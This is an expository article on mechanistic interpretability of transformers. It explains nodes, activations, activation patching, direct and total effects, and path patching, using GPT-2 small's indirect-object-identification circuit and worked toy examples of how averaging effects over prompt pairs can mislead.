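# Nodes and their activations: what an effect is an effect of in a transformer's computation graph

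## Transformers as graphs, and what it means to replace a value in one

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns a text into a prediction of the next word through a long series of intermediate results, each a list of numbers. Researchers who study how these networks produce their outputs treat an intermediate result as a variable, called a node. The node's activation is the list of numbers it holds for a particular text. To find out whether a node matters, researchers replace its activation with a different one and measure how much the prediction changes, which they call the effect. The details of the experiment determine whether the effect describes the node, the two activations, or the texts they came from.

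### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer receives its input text, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a position. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, splits "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into fourteen tokens, including the comma. "Mary" is at position 2, "John" is at positions 4 and 10, and the final "to" is at position 14.

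The smallest model of the family, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 124 million parameters. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it as a test model. For example, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares it with five models of the same size that differ only in their random seed.

For every position the model keeps a running sum, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. This is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token plus an encoding of its position, and every later component adds a vector to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole architecture this way, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Write $x_i^l$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to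 layer $l$, counting layers from zero. One layer then does two things:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^l + \sum_h \text{Attn}_i^{l,h}, \qquad x_i^{l+1} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l}).$$

The first step adds the outputs of the attention heads, the only components that carry information from one position to another. Head $h$ calculates

$$\text{Attn}_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^l\, W_{OV}^{l,h},$$

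a weighted sum over position $i$ and all positions before it, where $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix learned in training. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one. They come from comparing a vector calculated at position $i$, the query, with a vector calculated at each position $j$, the key. When $a_{ij}$ is large, the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$.

The second step adds the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The model also rescales the residual stream before each of these components, though the equations omit this. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final position's residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A single run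 from prompt to logits is called a forward pass.

### The calculation as a causal model

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define a model's computation graph as a set of nodes, with an arrow from one node to another exactly when the first node's output is a direct input to the second's calculation. They write $n(x)$ for the activation of node $n$ on prompt $x$. The researcher chooses which intermediate results to count as nodes. A common choice is the output of each head at each position, which gives 144 × 14 = 2,016 nodes on the fourteen-token sentence, not counting the MLPs.

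The residual stream makes the graph very dense. Every component adds to a sum that all later layers take as input, so a head has arrows to everything after it, not just to the next layer. Information can therefore always bypass any given component. The graph has no loops, because information runs only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones.

A graph of this kind is also a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables with a mechanism for each one, that is, a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) puts both the network and the algorithm that it supposedly implements into this form, so as to compare the two. In medicine or economics the mechanisms are usually unknown, and nobody can run the same patient's year twice with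 one thing changed. In a transformer every mechanism is a line of arithmetic with known weights, and anyone with the weights can repeat a forward pass exactly. The question "what would the output have been if this value had been different?" has a definite answer that takes one more forward pass to get. (What the value *means* is another matter.)

The notation for such questions comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The expression $\text{do}(n \leftarrow v)$ means replacing the equation that normally produces $n$ with the value $v$ and leaving every other equation unchanged. This is not the same as selecting prompts on which $n$ happens to equal $v$, because those prompts would also differ from the original in many other ways, including in whatever caused $n$ to equal $v$.

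### Replacing one value

The standard example is a small grammatical task, indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like the one about Mary and John. The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. Their main metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

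An experiment needs two prompts. The clean prompt is one on which the behaviour occurs, here the sentence about Mary and John. The reference prompt supplies the contrasting values. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", where no name is repeated and no continuation is clearly right. Activation patching then goes as follows, say for head 9 in layer 9 (written 9.9) at position 14:

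1. Run the model on the reference prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt as usual until layer 9.
3. Discard the vector that head 9.9 has just produced at position 14 and add the stored one to the residual stream in its place.
4. Let everything downstream recompute, which here means the MLP of layer 9, layers 10 and 11, and the logits. Read off the metric.

With $\mathcal{M}$ for the model and $\mathcal{L}$ for the metric, the effect of this replacement is

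$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}})) - \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{ref}})))).$$

A positive effect means the clean value helped. Kramár and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their signs are reversed. The formula covers one pair of prompts, and published figures are usually averages over many pairs.

Nothing before the replacement changes, and neither do the other heads of layer 9, which had already received their input. Positions 1 to 13 stay the same because no information flows backward. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes its patches in the same way, with the stored value overwriting one head at one position while all other heads, positions and MLPs "run unmodified". Here "unmodified" means only that these components are not overwritten, and their outputs still change wherever their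 inputs have changed.

Putting the reference value into the clean run is called noising. Denoising puts the clean value into the reference run. Its natural score is the metric after the replacement minus the metric on the untouched reference run, so a positive score again means that the clean value helped. In an example from *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses two prompts with the same opening, where the clean prompt ends with "John gave the bag to" and the reference prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to". He replaced the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only replacements at the position of the changed word could restore the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, this shifted to the final position. The experiment therefore tracks how information about who is giving the bag moves through the network. It doesn't show how the model knows that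 a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same node. Suppose an output needs two nodes at once. Noising either one in the clean run breaks the output, but denoising either one in the reference run has no effect because the other is still wrong. If either node is enough on its own, noising one has no effect, and denoising one fully restores the output.

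### Total and direct effects

Activation patching lets all later nodes respond to the replacement, so it measures the replacement's combined effect along all paths. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, explain the alternative with a three-node graph in which A feeds into B and C, and C feeds into B.

Suppose C = 2A and B = 3A + C, where A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the reference prompt. On the clean run, B is 5. Setting A to 0 everywhere makes B 0, so the total effect is 5. If we set A to 0 only along the arrow from A to B, C keeps its clean value of 2 and B becomes 2, so the direct effect is 3. If we set A to 0 only along the arrow from A to C, B becomes 3, so the indirect effect is 2. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, which is how Lieberum and colleagues define it.

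The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose instead that C = A and B = A × C. The clean value of B is 1, and cutting off either route brings it to 0, so the direct, indirect and total effects are all 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by adding a third term to the sum, the interaction. The paper's terms are easy to misread, because "total effect" there means the effect of swapping the entire prompt, and what activation patching measures for a component is an "indirect" effect, the part of the prompt's influence that passes through that component. The experiment is the same, but the prompt takes the place of A and the component takes the place of C.

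Changing the value carried by a single arrow is easy in a transformer because the input to each component is a sum. One subtracts the sender's clean output from the receiver's input and adds the sender's reference output, without editing the input to any other receiver. Wang and colleagues built path patching on this idea, holding all other heads at their clean values but letting the MLPs recompute. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components are treated as nodes. An influence that runs from a head through an MLP to the logits is direct in path patching but indirect for Lieberum and colleagues, who treat MLPs as nodes.

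Direct and total effects can differ greatly in practice. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. Among the 45 components with the largest direct effects on the answer, the top two had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came almost entirely through other heads, whose queries depended on its output.

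### The heads in the running example

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits with path patching and found 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, S1 and S2 are the two occurrences of "John", IO is "Mary" and END is the final position.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 | copy "John" one position forward, for the induction heads |
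| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | mark "John" as a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 | the same, by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | push the score of "Mary" down |
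| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | take over when the name movers are out of action |

Some of these labels are better supported than others. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers separately by feeding a name through each head's fixed matrix and on to the logits. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The labels "duplicate-token" and "induction" rest mostly on attention patterns and patching, and Wang and colleagues list checks on the weights that they did not have time to run. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also supports the name-mover label, since it denoised every head at the final position and again found that 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 scored highest. It calls 10.7 a backup head, but 10.7's score is negative there too, which fits the older label better.

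How important a head looks still depends on whether the experiment uses noising or denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Head 9.9 scored 2.58 under denoising, the highest of all 144 heads, but only 0.29 under noising. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads scored near zero under denoising but all ranked in the top 26 under noising. The reference prompts contained three unrelated names, so restoring a signal about where "John" first appeared gives the later heads no "Mary" to copy.

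Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they disabled all three name movers together and the metric fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. In the newer measurements, head 10.2 does act as a backup, with an effect that grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are disabled. But 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, which resemble the name movers most closely, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. The two teams measured slightly different things, since Wang and colleagues chose the group by direct effect and Vaidvanathan and colleagues let everything downstream recompute. I would guess that "backup" fits only some of the eight heads.

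## What a node is and what its activation is

In the patching experiment on Mary and John, "head 9.9 at position 14" referred both to a node and to that node's activation on one sentence. An experiment that changes something earlier in the network adds a third object, the node's value after the change.

### Three objects

Formally, a node is a function $n$ from prompts to vectors, and its activation on a prompt $x$ is the value $n(x)$. Kramár and colleagues give this definition for prompts of one fixed length, so a position exists in all of them or in none. When $n$ is head 9.9 at position 14, $n(x)$ is a list of 768 numbers that depends on the first fourteen tokens. A node has an activation on every prompt, even if the values are all zeros, although the word "activation" suggests that something has switched on.

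A node's activation is a function of the prompt, and it has an average only once a researcher specifies how often each prompt comes up. Wang and colleagues did this by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Given a distribution over prompts, the node becomes a random variable, with a mean, a spread and correlations with other nodes. All of these can change with the distribution, even if the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. In the task's own sentences one name always appears twice, so an average over those would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what they wanted to remove.

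The third object is the value under intervention, $n(x \mid \text{do}(m \leftarrow v))$, which is the value $n$ takes on prompt $x$ when we set an earlier node $m$ to $v$. Kramár and colleagues use it to find how a single key affects a head's attention. They take that key from the reference prompt, keep the head's query and other keys from the clean prompt, and recompute the attention weights. If $m$ has no path to $n$, the value is just $n(x)$.

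A node's activations on all possible prompts don't determine how the node responds to a change upstream. Predicting that response requires the node's local rule, the formula that turns its direct inputs into its output. For example, suppose the prompt is a number $x$, two nodes copy it, so that $p = x$ and $q = x$, and a third node subtracts them, $n = p - q$. Then $n$ is 0 on every prompt. But if $x$ is 2 and someone sets $p$ to 5, $n$ becomes 3, a value that no prompt produces. In another model with $n = 10(p - q)$, $n$ is also 0 on every prompt, but the same intervention gives 30.

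Values that no prompt produces also turn up in real experiments. Kramár and colleagues avoid them at the replaced node by always taking the new value from an actual reference prompt, which they note rules out setting a node to zero or to its average. Nodes downstream can still take such values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses geometry to show how combining parts of real activations can produce them. Suppose that a two-number activation always falls within a circle of radius $r$. A point with the horizontal coordinate of the circle's rightmost point and the vertical coordinate of its topmost point lies at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. Given enough swaps of this kind, the same happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

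Patching a head is similar, because the residual stream then adds one term from the reference prompt to terms from the clean prompt. The sum may be unnatural even though each term is natural. Grant and colleagues measured three common intervention methods on real networks and found that each produced activations further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. For instance, if the unnatural part lies in a direction that the next weight matrix multiplies by zero, that matrix's output doesn't change.

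The difference sometimes matters. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recreates the toy example in a real network by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts but that an intervention can trigger.

### When two nodes are the same

Kramár and colleagues identify a node by a token position and a site, which is a place in the architecture. They count four sites per attention head: the query, the key, the value vector (the content the head would pass on from a position) and the head's output before multiplication by a final matrix. In an MLP, each neuron is a site, where a neuron is one of the numbers the MLP holds after its nonlinear function. With neurons as sites, a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion nodes in Chinchilla.

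A node is therefore identified by its address, not its contents. Head 9.9 at position 13 and head 9.9 at position 14 are different nodes, even though they use the same matrices. Whether the address includes the position also affects how large a finding looks. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or 18%, but by their count it contains only 1.1% of the head-position pairs.

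Some papers define a node without a position. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) treats a whole component, such as head 10 in layer 6, as one node, so the node's activation is a table with one row for each position. With these coarser nodes, a head that helps at one position and hurts at another can appear to have no effect.

### The same position in different prompts

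A node's definition does not depend on which word is at its position. Kramár and colleagues ran one test on two unrelated fragments of text whose twelfth words are "erroneously" and "when". A researcher can easily copy activations between them, but the result is harder to describe, because "head 9.9 at position 12" processes an adverb in one prompt and a conjunction in the other.

Averages have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the sentence "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". If each name is one token, position 12 holds "gave", whereas in the sentence about Mary and John it holds "a". The final "to" is at position 15 instead of 14. A head's mean activation at position 12 over both sentences therefore mixes a verb with an article. Because their templates differ in this way, Wang and colleagues calculated each mean within a single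 template.

One solution is to construct the prompts so that each position has the same role in all of them. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses only single-token words and includes only prompts that pass an exact length check. The reference prompt must have the same alignment. The templates in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) achieve this by replacing only the repeated name with a third name. But prompts this uniform exclude most of what people write.

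The alternative is to name positions by their role. For indirect object identification the usual roles are IO, S1, S1+1 (the token after S1), S2 and END. A node named by role is a slightly different function. Write $i_R(x)$ for the position that role $R$ has in prompt $x$. Then

$$n_R(x) = \text{Attn}^{l,h}_{i_R(x)}(x),$$

so the prompt now determines both the vector and the position at which to look for it. On prompts from one template this agrees with the node at a fixed position. Across templates it doesn't. In the sentence about Mary and John, S1 is at position 4. Researchers call this order ABBA, after the sequence Mary, John, John and the answer Mary. In a BABA sentence the subject comes first, so S1 is at position 2.

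Roles still apply when the wording changes too much for fixed positions to work. One template in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reads "Then, [A] and [B] had a long argument, and afterwards [B] said to". Nobody gives anything in this template, so it has no counterpart to the word "drink", but it still has all five roles. But a node named by role has no value on a text without that role, so "head 5.5 at S2" is undefined in a paragraph where no name appears twice.

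Until recently, researchers mostly assigned roles by hand, while automatic methods for finding circuits (the parts of the graph responsible for a task) tended to ignore position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, combined the two. They divide every prompt into labelled spans, each of one or more tokens, and call the list of labels a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject. In another prompt "Black Plague" is the subject, and its two tokens count as one position. Their method then works in three steps:

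1. Score every arrow in the full graph of each prompt, with a separate score for each pair of token positions.
2. Add up the scores of all arrows that run between the same two spans, and average the sums over the prompts.
3. Select a circuit in the resulting abstract graph, which has one position per span, and translate it back into token positions to test it on a given prompt.

In one task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Circuits that distinguish positions matched the model's behaviour on this task about as well as circuits that don't, with orders of magnitude fewer arrows. The prompts all have the same length, so the comparison didn't need a schema. For more varied prompts, Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schema and apply it. When they also showed Claude which tokens the target model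 was most sensitive to, the resulting circuits were about as good as those from schemas written by people.

The choice of spans affects the results. For the task about years, people put the first two digits and the last two digits of the starting year in separate spans, and the language model did the same when it had the sensitivity information. Without that information, it put all four digits into one span, and small circuits then matched the behaviour of the model under study less well. In Llama-3-8B, a larger model, machine-made schemas did slightly better than the familiar roles on the task with two names. Haklay and colleagues suggest that those roles, which Wang and colleagues worked out for GPT-2 small, may not fit another model as well.

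Their method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, because information only flows from earlier positions to later ones. An arrow between IO and S1 can run only from IO to S1 in an ABBA sentence, and only from S1 to IO in a BABA sentence. A schema with both labels therefore can't cover both kinds of sentence, although each node, if named by role, is easy to compare across them individually.

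### Values in the nodes or on the arrows

Papers draw the same calculation as a graph in two ways. Kramár and colleagues put the intermediate results in the nodes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse, so that "nodes are functions and edges are values". "Function" here means the local rule. For example, head 9.9 is a procedure that takes in residual streams and outputs a vector, which the edges carry. When $n$ is defined as a function from prompts to vectors, it also includes everything that happens earlier in the network.

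As long as nobody intervenes, it makes no difference which drawing one uses. A component's output is the same whether one writes it in a box or next to each arrow that leaves the box. The drawings come apart in path patching, which changes an output for only one of the places it goes to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a small network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, in which every layer adds its output to its input:

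$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x).$$

The output of $f_0$ reaches the end both through $f_1$ and around it. Written out with a separate copy of the input for each path, this becomes

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input and $f_1$ squares its input. With $x = 1$ everywhere, $A$ is 3 and the result is $9 + 3 = 12$. To find out what $f_0$ contributes through $f_1$, we set only $x_3$ to 0, and the result becomes $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. In this run, the output of $f_0$ is 0 on the path through $f_1$ and 2 on the path that skips $f_1$.

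A graph with a single node for the output of $f_0$ can't express this, because a variable has one value at a time. A graph can express it if it has values on the arrows, or if its nodes are intermediate results with a separate node for each copy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues duplicate parts of the graph in this way until every path has its own input. A site and a position then no longer identify a unique node, since $f_0$ appears twice. Intermediate results as nodes are more convenient for asking what happens when a head's output changes for every receiver at once, but values on the arrows avoid much duplication when the question is about particular routes.

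### Some cases that test the distinction

Suppose heads 9.6 and 9.9 produce exactly the same vector $u$ at position 14 on one prompt. They are still two nodes, but some experiments can't separate them. Both heads add to the same sum, so replacing either one's output with the same vector $v$ leaves $u + v$ plus the other terms, and the effect is identical. Patching each head with its own output from a reference prompt can separate them, because those outputs will usually differ. If the two heads had equal outputs on every prompt, this patching would fail too, but one could still change only the query of 9.6, and then only 9.6 would respond. The two nodes would therefore have different values under an intervention even though they are the same function of the prompt.

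A node whose activation is zero is still a node. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few fixed directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and its value on a prompt is the amount of that direction in the sum, which for most features is zero. Setting such a feature to zero on that prompt changes nothing, whatever the feature does on other prompts, but giving it its value from another prompt may change the output a lot. Zero is the usual value for a sparse feature but an arbitrary one for a head's output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set heads to zero, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant.

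Weights are constants, so they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Ferrando and colleagues write the output of an MLP as a sum over neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u(x)\, w_u,$$

where $w_u$ is a fixed row of the second weight matrix and $n_u(x)$ is the activation of neuron $u$. The prompt determines how much of each row goes into the sum and has no influence on the row itself. One could call a weight a node whose function is constant, but patching it from another prompt would replace it with itself. Editing a weight is a different kind of change, because it alters the local rule. An edit to the matrix $W_{OV}$ of head 9.9 affects the head at all fourteen positions and on every other prompt. (The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are activations despite their name, since the model calculates them anew for each prompt.)

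A researcher can also insert an activation at a different node from the one it came from. If they store the output of head 9.9 at position 14 and insert it at position 13, the experiment is about the node at position 13. The same vector has different effects at the two positions because at position 14 it can directly affect the logits for the next word, while at position 13 it can affect them only if a head in layer 10 or 11 attends back to that position.

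Whether a patch moves a value to a different node can depend on how we name positions. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* describes patches between prompts with different numbers of worked examples. Each example takes six tokens, so with $n$ examples and no start marker, the final position is $6n + 3$, counting from zero. That is position 15 with two examples and 51 with eight. Patching a value from the end of the longer prompt to the end of the shorter one therefore moves it to a different node if we identify nodes by position number, but not if we identify them by the position's role in the prompt.

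### What "head 9.9 moves the name" can mean

The sentence "head 9.9 moves the name" specifies a site but no position or prompts. Depending on how one fills these in, it is a claim about an activation, a random variable or a function on all text.

For one prompt, the claim is that the head attends from position 14 to "Mary" at position 2 and that its output at position 14 raises the logit of "Mary". Someone with the model can check this by running one forward pass, reading the attention weight, and multiplying the head's output by the matrix that produces the logits. Confirming the claim on this prompt doesn't establish what the head does on others.

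Read as a claim about the task, the sentence is about the node at END on prompts drawn from Wang and colleagues' templates. They report that the name movers' attention to the indirect object averages 0.59. They also found, over 500 samples, that the more a head attends to a name, the more its output points toward that name (a correlation above 0.81). The heads could average 0.59 by putting that weight on the right name in every sentence, or by putting a weight near 1 on it in six sentences out of ten and almost none in the rest. We therefore need the distribution of a head's activations, not just their mean, to say that it moves the name on *most* prompts.

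Even if the claim holds across the task, the head's behavior may have different causes in different sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced, for one prompt at a time, which parts of earlier components' outputs cause each head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the name in both ABBA and BABA sentences, but the signals at the final position that control where it attends point in partly opposite directions in the two cases.

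Their BABA example is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads each mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA sentence the correct name is the first item in the pair, so this mechanism can't select it, and head 9.9 responds to more general cues about parallel and repeated structure. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive because a language model wrote them and another automatic check graded them. The difference between the signals doesn't depend on the descriptions.

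The scope of a claim about the task also depends on what counts as the task. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for different versions of it, such as sentences with three names instead of two. They tested seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small and found no pair in which each circuit worked on the other version's sentences. These results concern whole circuits, so head 9.9 might still do the same thing in all of them, but the results make it risky to assume so from one set of templates.

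The claim about all text is the most ambitious and has the least support. It covers the site at every position, since ordinary text has no S2 and any token can be the last one before a prediction. The most relevant evidence is Wang and colleagues' copying test on the head's fixed matrix. Because weights don't vary from prompt to prompt, the test supports the claim that if the head attends fully to a name, it will copy that name. Whether the head attends to names in a recipe or a computer program depends on its queries and keys on such texts, which the test bypassed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the dataset part of the definition of a behaviour because a component that does one thing on one kind of text may do something quite different on another.

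## From one replacement on one prompt to the effect of a node

A patching experiment uses two prompts at a time, but a claim such as "head 9.9 moves the name" usually covers a whole task. To support such a claim, researchers average the node's effect over many pairs of prompts. Which pairs they include and how they average can change both the size and the sign of the effect.

Write $Y(x)$ for the metric on prompt $x$. In this notation, the effect of one replacement, with clean prompt $x$ and reference prompt $x'$, is

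$$e(n; x, x') = Y(x) - Y(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x'))).$$

The total effect of the node is the expected value of this quantity over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, meaning an average in which each pair counts in proportion to its probability:

$$T_{\mathcal{D}}(n) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,e(n; x, x')\,].$$

Kramár and colleagues use this definition with the opposite sign. The metric in their experiments is a loss, which is lower when the prediction is better, so a positive value in their results still means that the clean value helped.

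An experiment on a single pair is the special case where $\mathcal{D}$ gives that pair probability one, so the average is just $e(n; x, x')$. Kramár and colleagues ran many of their tests this way, including one where the clean prompt asks for the country of Barcelona and the reference prompt asks for the country of Beijing. They point out that single pairs are easier to set up and check, and that researchers don't always have a distribution they want to generalize to.

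There is also an intermediate option. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep one clean prompt fixed and average over many reference prompts, to find out which paths through the network are responsible for that specific output. (They call the fixed prompt the "reference input", which is the opposite of the usage here.)

### Why the effect needs a distribution

The node's own value changes with the prompt. If head 9.9 attends to "Mary" on one prompt and to an uninformative word on another, replacing its output removes a name on the first prompt but little on the second.

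The same replacement can have different effects because the state of the other nodes also changes, and later components in a transformer combine a node's output with other outputs nonlinearly. No single constant therefore describes a node's influence across prompts. If $Y$ were $3n + r$, where $r$ doesn't depend on $n$, the effect would always be $3(n(x) - n(x'))$, and that constant would be 3. In a real transformer, by contrast, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that head 10.7, a negative name mover, has an average effect of −1.25 when the rest of the model runs normally, but +0.27 when they also replaced the outputs of the three name movers.

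Finally, "removing" a node has no meaning until someone specifies a replacement value, and even setting the activation to zero is a choice of value. In activation patching, the value comes from the reference prompt $x'$, so the result depends on how the experimenter matches clean prompts with reference prompts.

Matching the same clean prompts and reference prompts differently can change the average effect by a factor of two. For subject-verb agreement, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* pairs "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, with "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. Suppose a node's activation $n$ is +1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one, and $Y$ is $n$ when the clean prompt is singular and $-n$ when it is plural. Then $Y$ is 1 on every clean prompt. If the reference prompt always has the opposite grammatical number,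 the replacement lowers $Y$ to −1, so the effect is 2. If the experimenter picks reference prompts at random from an equal mix, half of them have the same number as the clean prompt and give an effect of 0, so the average effect is 1.

### Effects with opposite signs

Suppose the metric is a product of two nodes, $Y = m \cdot n$. The node $n$ is 1 on every clean prompt and 0 on every reference prompt. The node $m$ has the same value on both prompts of a pair, which is +1 for three quarters of the pairs and −1 for the rest. Replacing $n$ with its reference value sets $Y$ to 0, so the effect of each replacement equals $m$.

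| | $m = +1$ (3/4 of pairs) | $m = -1$ (1/4 of pairs) | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ on the clean prompt | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| $Y$ after the replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value of the effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No pair has an effect equal to the mean of 0.5. The mean depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the model. If a fraction $p$ of the pairs has $m = +1$, the mean effect is $2p - 1$, which is 0 for an equal mix and −0.5 if the proportions in the table are swapped. The mean absolute effect is 1 in all of these cases.

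Researchers who want to know how important a node is, and don't mind whether it helps or hurts, take an absolute value. They can do so after averaging, which gives $|\mathbb{E}[e]| = 0.5$ in the example, or before averaging, which gives $\mathbb{E}[|e|] = 1$. The second number can never be smaller than the first, and the two are equal only if no two pairs have effects of opposite sign. Kramár and colleagues measure the gap with a cancellation ratio,

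$$1 - \frac{|\sum e(n; x, x')|}{\sum |e(n; x, x')|},$$

where both sums run over the same pairs. It is 0 if nothing cancels and 1 if everything does. In the example it is 0.5. They report that effects often cancel across prompts in the task with two names.

Sometimes an experimenter wants positive and negative effects to cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a study of prompts that compare the sizes of two animals, with the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one as the metric. Some nodes store facts about animals, and others just favour common words. Suppose a node of the second kind raises the logit of "dog" by 1 relative to "walrus". This raises the metric by 1 when the question is which animal is smaller, and lowers it by 1 when the question is which is bigger. With equally many questions of both kinds, the node's mean effect is 0, while a node that stores the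 animals' sizes raises the metric on both kinds and has a mean effect above 0. The mean absolute effect is positive for both nodes, so it can't distinguish them.

The same averaging can mislead if the two kinds of prompts are not a deliberate control. If a node copies the right name on half of the prompts and the wrong name on the other half, its mean effect may also be 0, although the output depends on it on every prompt. Opposite effects should cancel if the researcher is looking for nodes that improve the answer overall, but not if the researcher is looking for any node that influences it.

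Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging in their definition, but before averaging in attribution patching, a method that estimates effects from slopes instead of measuring each one. They take it first there because errors in the estimates can make cancellation worse. For example, if the true effects on two pairs are +1 and −0.8, their mean is 0.1. If the estimates are +0.9 and −0.9, their mean is 0 and the node drops off the list of candidates. The mean absolute value is 0.9 for both the estimates and the true effects. A node can also score too high this way, but Kramár and colleagues then patch the top candidates one at a time, which reveals such mistakes but wouldn't reveal a node that never made the list. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, also take the absolute value for each pair before averaging, but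 for arrows instead of nodes.

Keeping the sign gives yet another ranking. Vaidvanathan and colleagues rank the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by signed mean effect, which puts head 8.6 first, at 1.21, and head 10.7 last, at −1.25. Ranking by the absolute value of the mean would put 10.7 first.

### How much effects vary between prompts

An average effect can also be small because a node matters on few prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested a version of the name task with only six names. Each clean prompt uses two of them and the reference prompt adds a third, which makes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs of prompts. In a few cases, they found nodes that respond to only one name. Suppose such a node has an effect of 1.2 when its name is the right answer, which happens in 20 of the 120 pairs, and no effect otherwise. Its mean effect is 0.2. With a hundred names, the mean would be 0.012, and the node would probably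 be left out of the circuit. Taking absolute values doesn't help, because no effects cancel. Kramár and colleagues add that whether this small average is desirable depends on the researcher's goal.

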